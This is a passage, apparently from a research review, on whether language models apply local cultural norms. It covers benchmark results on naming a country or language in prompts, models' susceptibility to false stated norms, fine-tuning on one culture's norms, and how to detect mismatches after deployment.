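The versions that state the custom also test whether a model's error comes only from not knowing it. Suppose that only 15% of people in Q blame the man when the story says that villagers share tools freely. A model that simply didn't know the custom should now drop from 60% to about 15%. If it stays at 60%, it is treating permission as a moral rule that no custom can waive. The versions in which people always ask first check whether the model becomes lenient whenever a story mentions any custom.

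The test would need dozens of objects rather than one spade, preferably chosen by people in each country. It could also cover places in a queue. For example, a woman might return to a place that a friend or a stranger has kept for her, in a town where people are allowed to leave the line or one where they aren't.

The number of people matters too. With *n* people per version, the margin of error on the 30-point difference is roughly

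1.96 × √(Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where the sum runs over the four local percentages, written as fractions. For 100 people per version this gives about 17 points, which is enough to show that kinship matters more in Q but not to say how much more. With 400 people, the margin falls to about 9.

The test should also keep the full spread of local answers for each version, not just the majority's answer. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked people in five countries whether someone should follow a local custom or a personal preference. Participants agreed least when they judged their own culture. Models often matched the majority's choice but poorly predicted how divided people were, with a correlation of 0.24 at best. In the invented example, a fifth of the people in Q object when a cousin takes the spade, and the man's cousin may be one of those who object.

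## Does naming the country or writing in the local language correct the judgment?

If a model has learned a custom but still answers from its default profile, stating where the scene takes place might be enough to correct its judgment. Users can do this in a few words, and developers can do it without retraining the model. How well it works depends partly on what else the prompt contains.

### One present, eight prompts

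Arif and colleagues measured the effect with CultureLens, their test of 9,261 situations from 75 countries, which uses eight kinds of prompt. For the Indonesian birthday party, the basic prompt describes only the scene and asks what the host should do with the present. Other versions add that the scene takes place in Indonesia, that people don't open gifts immediately, or, falsely, that they do. Where a situation involves a broader value, such as not giving offence, some versions also mention it.

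Three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B) each answered them once by choosing between two options (here, putting the gift aside or opening it right away) and once by writing advice in its own words. Two LLM judges decided whether the written advice fitted the custom in the country profile. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the three models.

| What the prompt adds to the situation | Chose the right option | Wrote fitting advice |
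|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9–77.8% | 40.4–51.9% |
| Country | 75.6–87.3% | 58.2–74.5% |
| Value | 81.6–94.1% | 60.8–75.1% |
| True norm | 85.6–97.8% | 76.0–82.4% |
| Country and value | 85.4–95.5% | 75.9–88.8% |
| Country and true norm | 93.4–98.3% | 92.6–95.5% |
| Country, value and true norm | 94.7–99.5% | 91.8–98.1% |
| Country and false norm | 29.1–44.0% | 16.2–42.9% |

The rows that mention a value cover only 3,495 of the situations, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

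Naming the country improved the written advice by 15 to 23 points, depending on the model, but the models still chose the right option much more often than they wrote fitting advice. Arif and colleagues conclude that models often recognise a custom without producing it. Guessing could explain much of this gap, however. If a model knows the custom in a share *k* of the situations and guesses in the rest, then

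share of right choices = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

Calculated backwards from the scores with the country named, *k* is about 51% for Llama, 67% for Gemma and 75% for Qwen. This is close to how often their written advice fitted the custom, which was 58%, 63% and 75% of the time respectively. The calculation wrongly assumes that the models guess at random when they don't know a custom, so this is only a rough check.

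Some of the written advice that failed the test was also reasonable. Arif and colleagues read 60 answers that the judges had called partly right, all from prompts that named the country. In 36 of them, the advice was accurate about the country but left out the custom being tested. For example, Gemma's answer about how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend listed thermal baths, museums and walks, but left out family, which was in the country profile. A Hungarian probably wouldn't call that a mistake. People who checked a sample of the answers accepted 59% of them, while the judges accepted about 49%.

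### What the models assume when nobody names a country

When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

Arif and colleagues also read 45 wrong answers for the other countries. All but one recommended something specific that conflicted with the local custom. The recommendations reflected the manners of a fairly informal English-speaking office, such as filling a silence in a meeting, calling a colleague by her first name, treating a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional, and giving everyone's opinion equal weight regardless of age.

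The same preference shows up inside the models. Just before a model starts its answer, it has turned the prompt into a long list of numbers, called its state. Let **h**₀ be the state when the prompt names no country and **h**₁ the state when it does. The researchers measured how far naming the country moves the state with

shift = |**h**₁ − **h**₀| / |**h**₀|.

In all three models, the United States had the smallest average shift of the 75 countries. Countries with larger shifts also tended to gain more from being named, with correlations between .49 and .65. So when the prompt names no country, a model seems to be in nearly the same state as when it names the United States. This agrees with the 90-society survey, in which most models' default profiles were closest to their own estimates for the United States.

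"English-speaking" describes this default only loosely, since 30 countries had a smaller shift than New Zealand in Gemma. Shifts and gains are also only correlated, as nobody tested whether changing the size of a shift would change the advice.

### Blocking a false statement inside the model

Adding a false norm to a prompt that named the country reduced the share of fitting advice by 32 to 47 points. All three models then did worse than when the prompt gave only the situation. When the prompt placed a dinner in Sweden without stating a norm, Llama's advice was that declining a second helping is polite. When the prompt also stated the opposite, its advice was that declining is impolite in Sweden. Some of Llama's wrong choices also came with invented reasons, such as the claim that men in Spain avoid shaking hands with the left hand because people consider it unclean.

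Arif and colleagues tested whether the models could still have given the right answer. A language model processes text in layers, each of which can carry information from earlier words to the current one. The researchers blocked this transfer from the false statement to the answer, so the statement was still in the prompt but the models could no longer look back at it while writing. The share of fitting advice rose from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14% to 67% in Gemma, about as high as when the prompt contained no false norm.

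The researchers then grouped the situations by whether a model had given fitting advice when the prompt named only the country. The table shows how often the model's advice in each group fitted the real custom when the prompt stated a false custom.

| Advice when the prompt gave only the country | Llama | Llama, false norm blocked | Gemma | Gemma, false norm blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 26% | 89% | 18% | 86% |
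| Not fitting | 7% | 14% | 7% | 26% |

Blocking the false norm helped mostly where the model had already given correct answers about the custom, because the false statement had been overriding information that was still available. Blocking it recovered little where the model lacked that information.

Cutting the connection in every layer is close to deleting the sentence, so it isn't surprising that the old answer came back. Cutting it in only a few layers gives better evidence. When the researchers blocked the false norm in four of Llama's 32 layers, the model gave the right advice in 66% of the situations where it had learned the custom. Blocking the norm in six of Gemma's 48 layers brought its figure to 73%. Both models usually gave the right advice even though the false statement was still accessible in all the other layers. Qwen's design didn't allow this kind of blocking, so the researchers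 overwrote its internal record of the sentence, with a similar result.

Following a stated norm isn't always a failure, though. A user who describes how people behave at a party may want the model to take that as given. Qwen often seems to have treated the prompts this way, opening with phrases such as "Based on the specific cultural context you provided". In an Egyptian example, it mentioned the usual practice but set it aside, as many people would in an exam, because the prompt had specified something else.

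How often the models gave the right advice depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false norm. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, only 5 to 8% of the advice was right. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, 43% of Llama's advice was right, 60% of Gemma's and 91% of Qwen's. This is a problem for assistants that search the web, because they receive a mistaken travel page as a source, like the guide.

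Naming the country could even make a false norm more convincing. Llama resisted false norms 28% of the time when the prompt named no country and 18% when it did, and Gemma's figure fell from 26% to 17%. Naming the country also made true norms more convincing, which helped. When Gemma was told only that most people point with their chin, it called this a trick question and said people use a finger. It accepted the claim once the prompt mentioned Samoa, where the custom is real.

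### Training models to resist false norms

Arif and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on good answers to prompts that named only the country. This improved the models' advice on such prompts by 5 to 12 points, but it also made them more likely to accept a false norm stated in the prompt. When a prompt contained one, the fine-tuned models gave the right advice only 4 to 15% of the time.

The researchers then added training examples in which the answer corrects a false norm before giving advice. This raised the figure to between 85 and 92%. It was just as high for the eight countries they left out of the training, so the models had learned a way of handling stated norms rather than facts about particular countries.

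These results probably overstate how well the models would handle ordinary errors. For the eight left-out countries, the retrained Llama gave fitting advice 68% of the time when the prompt named only the country, but 86% of the time when the prompt also contained a false norm. The false norm must have helped, because it reveals that the question is about when to open a present and is the exact opposite of the truth, so the model only has to contradict it. A web page that is out of date, or right about one region and wrong about another, doesn't provide such a hint.

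The training also made the models follow true norms 5 to 7 points less often than before any fine-tuning, and it made them less willing to go along with a genuine request from a person in the scene.

### Knowing where a user lives and not using it

The prompt in CultureLens names the country, but chatbot users are more likely to hint at it. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models notice such hints and act on them. In one conversation, a user mentions buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac, then asks what temperature it shows in a picture. The answer should be in Celsius for this user and in Fahrenheit for an American. The researchers chose units of measurement because each country has fixed ones, which makes the right answer much clearer than it would be for manners.

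The study used 3,672 such conversations about temperature, distance, speed, room size and price, set in ten countries. The best model from each of four families identified the user's country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two. With no hints, these models used the right unit in roughly 30 to 60% of conversations, and their choice of units improved much more slowly as hints were added. Even after two hints, they did much worse at choosing units than at identifying the country, although the prompt asked them to suit the answer to the user's background.

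The models did far better when Miao and colleagues prompted them to work out the user's background before answering. This closed most or all of the gap in the larger models, but smaller ones still had trouble. The models could therefore identify a user as French and had learned that France uses Celsius, but often didn't combine the two facts unless prompted.

Most of the models were small or built for speed, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the largest current models may do this without being told. Manners are probably harder than units, though, because a question about temperature always needs a unit, while a shopping assistant asked for a clock has no cue that a Chinese custom matters.

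The experiment also suggests that a model's defaults can mix American assumptions with habits from elsewhere. With no hints, the models mostly declined to guess the user's country, and those that did guess usually picked the United States. Yet the models mostly answered in metric units, which Americans don't generally use.

### Language or country?

Writing in the local language is another easy remedy. Persian prompts greatly improved models' use of *taarof*, and prompts in local languages slightly improved models' estimates of everyday norms in 16 societies. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) compared the effects of language and country directly. The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 63 questions from two international surveys of values. The prompts were in 11 languages, each matched to one country or region, such as Hindi to India.

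Some prompts used the local language and asked the model to reply as a human. Others asked it to reply as, say, an Indian person, either in the local language or in English. For each survey question or group of questions, the researchers calculated the correlation across countries between the models' answers and those of people. An earlier version of the paper, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), gives these averages:

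| Prompt | Hofstede survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | .10 | .23 |
| Local language, country named | .28 | .38 |
| English, country named | .53 | .44 |

Changing the language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a country did, but most of those changes had little to do with how people in the countries differ. Naming a country and also writing in its language produced lower correlations than naming the country alone.

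English has no such advantage on another measure, which compares the pattern of the model's ratings on the 23 most varied World Values Survey questions with that of people in each country. The average correlation was .57 in the local language with the country named, .55 in English with the country named, and .47 in the local language alone. It is therefore fairly safe to say that naming the country helps more than changing the language, and that doing both has no clear further benefit.

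Neither naming the country nor writing in the local language removed the models' default judgment. Whichever country the prompt named, the models' answers usually stayed closest to those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. When the models replied in English as an Indian person, their answers correlated at .20 with Indians' answers and .72 with Americans'.

These are questions about broad values, such as whether divorce is justifiable, and the models date from 2024. Newer models seem to have a similar problem. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions. Mentioning a country often shifted their answers a lot, but not always towards the answers of people who live there.

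Persian may have helped so much with taarof because a model can fall back on stock phrases, which don't help it choose a number on a survey scale. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model's skill in a language doesn't guarantee that it represents the speakers' culture well. CultureLens can't show how much language matters for etiquette, because all its prompts are in English.

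### When the guest wants to keep his shoes on

A model that knows the local custom still has to decide how closely a particular person should follow it. PACT, a test by Borah and colleagues, presents conflicts between a local norm and a person's preference. In one example, a guest in a Japanese home would rather keep their shoes on, but the host expects visitors to take them off. In another, a diner in India wants to start while the food is hot instead of waiting for the host. The model has to recommend the custom or the preference, and neither counts as the correct answer.

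The models differed in how often they chose the preference over the custom. Llama 3.1 8B did so most often, followed by GPT-5.4 mini. Mistral 7B nearly always chose the custom, even when the host and the guest would both have been happy to ignore it. Small Qwen and DeepSeek models also favoured the custom, but less consistently. Two travellers in the same situation could therefore get opposite advice about their shoes if they used different assistants.

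Post-training seems to account for some of this. The post-trained Llama was more likely than its base version to allow the preference, while the post-trained Mistral and DeepSeek models were less likely than theirs. The models were also more likely to allow a preference based on health, diet or personal style than one based on habit or convenience.

The models were also more permissive about scenes in Western and Latin American countries than about scenes in most of Asia and the Middle East. The country made a difference of 7.8 percentage points, compared with about one point for a person's age or gender. Some of this difference may be accurate, since societies do differ in how strictly they enforce norms. It may equally reflect a stereotype that people in Asia care less about their own preferences.

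Borah and colleagues compared the models with 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, who said what they would do and what others would consider appropriate. On these questions, the Qwen, GPT and Llama models chose the custom more often than people did. Mistral, the strictest model in the main test, gave answers among the closest to people's. The ranking of models evidently depends on how the question is asked.

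Giving a model the participants' country, age and gender didn't reliably help. It brought two of the six models closer to how often people chose the custom, made DeepSeek noticeably worse and had little effect on the other three.

### A likely custom or a stereotype

Naming the country helps most for people whom the model's default advice serves worst. In CultureLens, it improved the written advice for at least 74 of the 75 countries in every model. The average gain was 16 to 24 points outside the five English-speaking countries and 3 to 7 points within them.

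Asking a model to answer as someone of a particular nationality can also produce a caricature. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe its ideal job as a Dutch person, it once chose leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade".

It can be hard to notice that a model is giving everyone from a country the same advice if the advice is sensible. Suppose 70% of hosts in a country put presents aside and 30% open them at once. If a model switches from always recommending opening presents at once to always recommending putting them aside, its advice will suit 70% of hosts instead of 30%, but that advice will be wrong for the hosts it used to suit. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a trade-off of this kind, in which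 models that fit their answers to a place more accurately also give less varied answers.

Guessing a user's country from hints such as a phone number is also risky, because the hints don't show how the person grew up. Miao and colleagues warn that adapting too eagerly can perpetuate stereotypes and overlook people who belong to two cultures. Although the wrong temperature units are easy to correct, a wrong guess about someone's family or religion may offend them.

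The user's own country is often the wrong guide to manners. An Indonesian going to a birthday party in Texas needs to know what Texans do with presents, so an assistant would do better to ask where the party is than to infer where she comes from. It can then tell her what many hosts there do, and believe her if she says her hosts are different.

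## Does training on one culture's norms help or harm judgments about another?

Fine-tuning taught Llama to use taarof with Iranians. A model that has learned to turn down a free taxi ride in Tehran might refuse sincere offers in Toronto, or it might be better at recognising a polite no in India. One way to find out is to train copies of a model on different cultures and test every copy on every culture. If the copies have learned something specific to a culture, each should do best on the culture it was trained on.

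### Ten cultures, ten adapters

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, ran this test with ten cultures defined by language and country. For example, Iraq and Jordan represented Arabic culture, and Argentina and Mexico represented Spanish culture. For each culture, they trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

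The training text came from answers to the World Values Survey, Wikipedia articles on each culture, and scenarios from the etiquette test NormAd. The adapters then classified texts, mostly online posts, as offensive or not. The test drew on 59 existing datasets with about 68,600 texts.

To measure whether the adapters had specialised, Adilazuarda and colleagues defined a distinctiveness score. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be the score of the adapter for culture *i* when tested on culture *j*. Then

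distinctiveness = (1/*n*) × Σ (*M*ᵢᵢ / the highest score of any adapter on culture *i*),

where *n* is the number of cultures. If every adapter is the best one for its own culture, the result is 1.

Suppose there are two cultures and the scores are as follows.

| | Tested on culture 1 | Tested on culture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | 60 | 50 |
| Adapter 2 | 66 | 55 |

Distinctiveness is (60/66 + 55/55)/2, or about 0.95, which is close to the perfect score of 1 even though adapter 2 is better at everything. Worse, ten adapters that had learned nothing would score exactly 1, because they would all tie.

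Comparing each adapter with its rival on the same culture avoids this:

home advantage = ½ × [(60 − 66) + (55 − 50)] = −0.5.

So these two adapters have no home advantage at all.

### Did the narratives help?

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that adding Wikipedia and NormAd to the survey consistently makes the adapters more distinct, but their results support this only for NormAd.

| Training text | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
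|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and norm scenarios | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The norm scenarios raised the score in all three models, but by only 0.02 in Gemma and Qwen, which could easily be chance. Adding Wikipedia raised it only in Llama. Adding both lowered it in Gemma and Qwen and left it unchanged in Llama. This makes it doubtful that stories and descriptions help in themselves, since adding more of them undid the gain.

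Llama's rise from 0.76 to 0.89 is the only large effect. The appendix gives each Llama adapter's result on each culture as a share of the best adapter's result there, so one can average the adapters' results on the cultures they were trained on separately from their results on other cultures.

| Training text for Llama | Home adapter | Other nine adapters | Cultures where the home adapter was best |
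|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.79 | 2 of 10 |
| Survey and norm scenarios | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1 of 10 |

With the norm scenarios, distinctiveness rose by about 0.13 for the home adapters and about 0.09 for the other nine, so most of the rise did not come from matching the adapter to the culture. The home advantage grew from 0.04 to 0.08, which is some evidence of specialisation. With Wikipedia, the home advantage disappeared.

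In the survey results, the Spanish adapter did best for eight of the ten cultures, even the American and German ones. On Arabic posts, it scored more than twice as high as the Arabic adapter.

Training on Argentine and Mexican survey answers may have improved Llama's judgments about Iraq by teaching it how to answer the question. The answers themselves seem unlikely to show what offends people in Iraq. Before training, Llama failed to give a usable answer about 21% of the time. This fell to 11% after training on the survey, and to 9% with the norm scenarios. An adapter that happened to learn the format well would do better on every culture.

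Another experiment fits this explanation. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained a single Llama adapter on all ten cultures' survey answers. It averaged 34.6 on the offensiveness tests, compared with 28.0 for separate adapters trained on one culture each and 30.0 for Llama without this training. For nine of the ten cultures, it scored higher than the culture's own adapter. Including other cultures' answers did no harm here, but the combined adapter was also trained on far more data. In Gemma and Qwen, separate adapters did not beat the untrained model on average, whichever mix of training texts was used.

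The test also doesn't measure everyday norms directly. Spotting an insult requires some knowledge of what people find offensive, but it doesn't test other norms, such as when to open a present. Some of the Arabic, Chinese and Turkish test sets are for spam detection, and one of the sets listed for Korean came from Reddit.

Most of the "narratives" were not stories either. The Wikipedia articles describe cultures from the outside. NormAd does include very short stories, such as one in which Elena texts Tom before visiting and asks when she should leave, but the training text also gave the rule and an explanation, so the model did not need to infer the norm from events. Some of the Wikipedia articles were also about the wrong countries, with those on Spain, Portugal and England standing in for Latin America, Brazil and the United States. The Korean adapter had 27 norm scenarios to learn from,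 compared with 239 for the Arabic one.

### Examples from the country next door

If training on one culture helps with others, it might help most with neighbouring ones. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for this in the Arab world. They used about 3,200 statements about daily life in 13 Arab countries, each with one correct ending and two wrong ones. They gave a model 12 examples from one country, then tested it on questions about all 13. They either put the examples in the prompt or trained the model to prefer them to its own answers.

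Twelve examples had a large effect on some models. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 52% to about 69% on multiple-choice questions, whichever Arab country the examples came from. Gemma 2 9B gained 23 points from training, though it started at 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. SILMA, a model built for Arabic, started at 71% and gained at most about one point.

The results with examples from elsewhere cast doubt on the idea that cultural knowledge is spreading from one Arab country to another. The table shows Qwen's accuracy on the questions about Arab countries.

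| Source of the 12 examples | Examples in the prompt | Training on the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Arab countries (average) | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| Aceh, Indonesia | 69.1% | 67.2% |
| Papua, Indonesia | 71.1% | 67.2% |
| United States | 68.7% | 69.9% |

Without any examples, Qwen scored 51.7%. American examples were about as useful as Arab ones for answering questions about Arab customs. Almheiri and colleagues take this as a sign that cultural common sense transfers widely. The result could equally mean that the examples showed Qwen what kind of answer the test required, as the surveys may have done for Llama.

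Their second test format gives slightly better evidence for a regional effect. Here the researchers scored the probabilities that a model assigned to the endings instead of asking it to pick from a list. Arab examples in the prompt raised the scores of Qwen and ALLaM, an Arabic model, by about 3 points, while Indonesian and American examples raised them by 1 to 2. But when the researchers trained the two models on the examples, the American examples led to higher scores in both than the Arab examples did on average. On the multiple-choice questions, Arab examples in the prompt lowered ALLaM's score by 15 points. Similar customs and geographic closeness between countries both predicted the gains poorly.

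Models may use some of the same neurons, their individual units, for related cultures. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) located the neurons that mattered most for questions about one country. Switching these off tended to lower the scores for related cultures too. But there was no clear pattern on NormAd, the paper's closest test to everyday manners.

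### Gains at home and losses abroad

The clearest case of harm comes from *Multi-Cultural Norm Base* (2024), a study with a different aim. Pham, Qu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write about 156,000 norms for six cultures (American, British, Canadian, Indian, Afghan and Chinese). They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on these norms and another on NormBank, an older collection of human-written norms, almost 30% of which are North American. Both copies then judged whether statements about etiquette were right for a given region. The table gives their F1 scores.

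| Region | No training | NormBank | Six cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Europe | 82.6 | 84.1 | 92.3 |
| India | 71.0 | 69.6 | 80.7 |
| Middle East and Africa | 71.0 | 69.1 | 78.9 |
| East Asia | 70.0 | 66.9 | 77.0 |
| Latin America | 67.7 | 63.9 | 76.1 |

NormBank improved the model's judgments in the region where much of its text came from and worsened them in the four other regions. This is consistent with norms learned from one society overwriting or crowding out others. But the losses are only 1 to 4 points, and format may again partly explain them, because NormBank lists a behaviour with a set of conditions, whereas the test uses ordinary sentences.

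Training on norms from six cultures improved scores for every region. Scores rose by almost 10 points each for India and the West, which supplied most of the norms, and by 8 for Latin America, which supplied none. So perhaps a fifth of the benefit depended on having norms from the region being judged, and the rest came from something more general. Part of the rest may be real transfer between cultures, since much etiquette, such as greeting people and not interrupting, is similar in Latin America and the West.

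An older experiment shows how much shared norms alone can improve a model's estimates of moral views in other countries. In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on survey answers about 19 moral topics from 44 countries. The correlation between its estimates for 11 other countries and people's answers there rose from .23 before this training to .76 after it.

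That is a large gain for countries the model had no survey data on. But the correlation covers every combination of country and topic, so much of it may come from what countries have in common, such as condemning violence more than divorce. Learning the world's average also made GPT-2 slightly worse at matching the moral views of English speakers, the group it had matched best. Its agreement with a set of their moral ratings fell from .80 to .72.

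Correcting a model for some groups can also leave another group the worst represented. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three models' answers with survey answers from 63 groups defined by country, sex, age and education. They then trained the Polish model Bielik on the five groups it represented worst, and its answers moved closer to those of all five. After the training, the worst-represented groups were older Chinese people instead of older Americans. This change in ranking doesn't by itself show that the model became less accurate for any group, but Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude from the results for each country that the training mostly redistributed the error.

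Training a model on a country's norms may also make it worse for some people in that country. In *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), fine-tuning brought models' answers closer to those of the target cultures but reduced the range of answers, often to one or two dominant ones. A family with unusual customs could therefore get worse advice from a model trained on its own country's norms.

### Learning from how people react

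People who move abroad mostly learn local manners by getting them wrong and noticing the reaction. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tested whether models can do something similar while their weights stay fixed.

The researchers used Gemini and existing collections of norms to write 1,264 scenes set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each scene, a small model, the learner, tries to get something from a local person played by a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. Gemma is given the relevant norm but told not to explain it, and it grants the request only if the learner respects the norm. After at most four turns each, Gemma also judges the learner, scoring it 1 for following the norm, 0 for partly following it and −1 for breaking it.

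In the most successful method, the learner received its score after each conversation and wrote a note describing the norm it had inferred, such as handing over business cards with both hands. Before the next conversation, it was given its most relevant notes. All six learners improved. Gemma 4 E4B's average score rose from 0.13 to 0.34 and Qwen3 8B's from −0.17 to 0.01, while both Llama models stayed below zero. Updating the notes after every turn worked less well, perhaps because it is hard to infer a norm from a single remark.

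These figures overstate how well the method works, because each scene came up three times and the model always received its earlier notes on that scene. On scenes the models had not seen before, set in the same five countries, the notes raised Gemma's score by 0.12 and Qwen's by 0.06. This is still evidence that the models had learned something they could apply to new situations.

The models might just have been reminded of customs they had learned in pretraining. To check this, Liu and colleagues wrote 15 scenes with invented norms, such as showing special respect to children instead of elders, and didn't name a country. The notes raised Gemma's average from −0.42 to −0.03. So Gemma can learn a norm from reactions alone, although it still broke these norms at least as often as it followed them.

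Real hosts don't score their guests, and many would never let a guest know that he had offended them. A model also plays the local person in these scenes, so a learner may be adapting to Gemma's portrayal of a Japanese host. People accepted 92% of the judge's verdicts in a sample of 60, which supports the accuracy of the scoring more than the realism of the portrayal.

Liu and colleagues didn't test a learner's Japanese notes in France, so their study doesn't show whether lessons from one country mislead a model in another. Notes have a practical advantage over training because a developer can file them by country and show the model only the relevant ones, whereas new weights affect every conversation.

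### What an experiment with real stories would need

None of these studies trained a model on stories that people in two societies had written for their own readers. In the closest attempt, *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) trained four models on about 800 Arabic proverbs or 1,000 examples of explained poetry, then asked them questions about Arab customs. Average scores barely changed (−0.2 points with proverbs and 0.0 with poetry).

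For comparison, Attia and colleagues also trained the models on 980 questions about Arabic grammar and usage. Scores on customs rose by 2.4 points after this training, and all four models improved. The gain could still be due to chance, because the test had only 180 questions. But if they had trained the models only on a cultural text and seen a similar rise, they might well have attributed it to the text's cultural content.

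A decisive experiment would therefore start with identical copies of one model and give each a different diet:

- stories by Indonesian writers for Indonesian readers
- stories by American writers for American readers, matched for length, genre and period
- the same norms from both countries, stated as plain rules
- ordinary text of the same length from each country, such as repair manuals, with few norms in it
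- nothing.

The rules would show whether the story form matters, and the manuals would show how much of any gain comes from language or practice. The model should be unlikely to have met the stories in pretraining, so they can't be famous novels. If one set is in Indonesian and the other in English, any difference might come from the language, but translating them can change the norms, as happened in the French version of *Moral Stories*. It is probably safest to run the experiment both with the original texts and with translations.

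The test would use situations that don't appear in the stories and that people in the two countries judge differently. Asking each copy for the moral of a new story, using Wu and Piper's method, would be a weak test because readers in the same country differed almost as much as readers in different countries.

Each story-trained copy's results on another country should also be compared with those of the copy trained on manuals from the same country as the stories. If the copy trained on American stories did worse on Indonesian parties than the copy trained on American manuals, the stories harmed its judgments, and if it did better, they helped.

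Size is the main obstacle. With *n* disputed situations per country and an accuracy of about 60%, the margin of error on the home advantage, as defined for the two adapters above, is roughly

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*).

With 400 situations, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Pham and colleagues' study found a region-dependent benefit of only about 2 points, and reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 2,300 situations per country. Researchers would also have to repeat every training run several times, because two copies of a model trained on the same stories in a different order won't give quite the same answers.

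## How can a mismatch be found once a system is in use?

A company whose assistant answers people in a hundred countries can't ask local people to check every reply. It has to find the bad replies among millions of conversations, most of which don't involve manners. Before that, it has to decide what counts as bad, because people in the same country often disagree about what is acceptable.

### Whose approval counts

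A mismatch is easy to recognise when nearly everyone in the deployment culture agrees. When people there disagree, as hosts may about when to open presents, it seems fairer to record what share of them would accept the model's advice, and to call it a mismatch only when that share is small, say under a fifth. This cut-off is arbitrary, and it should be higher where a mistake would cause more than brief embarrassment.

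A national average may also be based on the wrong people's answers. Students fill in many of the surveys, but they may not be the people who decide what is acceptable in a given situation. For example, it is mostly up to the host whether a guest may keep his shoes on, and it is up to the mourners whether a joke suits a funeral.

Some users know the custom and reject it. In explaining the rules it sets for its models, OpenAI says that if they obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That argument for leaving choices to users is about instructions in general, but it also applies to a user who wants to ignore a custom. Similarly, in Borah and colleagues' PACT scenarios, neither the custom nor the preference counts as correct. Still, ignoring a custom sometimes affects other people. A guest who walks across a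 Japanese host's floor in his shoes affects the host more than a diner who finishes her plate in Egypt affects anyone else. A reasonable standard is for the assistant to mention how others are likely to react and then, in most cases, help.

A mismatch is harder to identify when a norm hurts someone. Suppose most people in a town think married women shouldn't have jobs, and an employer there asks an assistant to write a letter rejecting an applicant because she is married. Most people in the town, though not the applicant, would approve of the letter.

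The case for adapting to local norms starts from the fact that an assistant always applies somebody's norms, which will mostly be the source culture's if its developer does nothing. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues argue in *Cultural Compass* (2026) that models that get local norms wrong can offend people, reinforce stereotypes, lose users' trust and impose the values of dominant cultures. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) likewise calls for AI that respects local laws and reflects local norms and values.

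Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, showed 60 people from 12 countries short exchanges with an assistant and asked whether the assistant had shown a fault, such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. The majority answer was the same in every country on only one of 11 questions. Some of these differences are probably noise, because five people are too few to represent a country, but the result makes a single answer key hard to defend for worldwide use.

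OpenAI also makes the case for common limits. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, calls human safety and human rights "paramount" and sets red lines to protect them. Someone might want such limits because the people a norm harms, like the rejected applicant, are often outnumbered or have little say in it, so a survey average can hide their objections. Turiel's view of morality supports this position, but his dispute with Shweder showed that societies can disagree about which acts cause harm.

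The two positions are compatible if the limits are few. A monitor can respect both by checking separately whether a reply describes the local norm correctly and whether its advice is acceptable. A tourist in a country that jails people for insulting the king needs to know about that law, whatever the developer thinks of it. In the employer's case, a good assistant could accurately report what the neighbours think and still refuse to write the letter.

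### Sorting norms, then looking for violations

Cultural Compass (January 2026) is a method for finding norm violations in open conversation rather than in multiple-choice answers. It first classifies each norm along six dimensions, which the table applies to the Egyptian custom of leaving a little food on one's plate.

| Dimension | What it records | The Egyptian custom |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural context | Whose norm it is | Egypt |
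| Situational context | Whether it holds generally or only in some situations | Meals at someone's home |
| Interactional context | Whether it applies between people, between a person and an AI, or both | Between people |
| Domain of conduct | Behaviour, belief or language | Behaviour |
| Mode of articulation | Whether it describes a practice or gives a command | Describes a practice |
| Basis of adherence | Law or informal pressure | Informal pressure |

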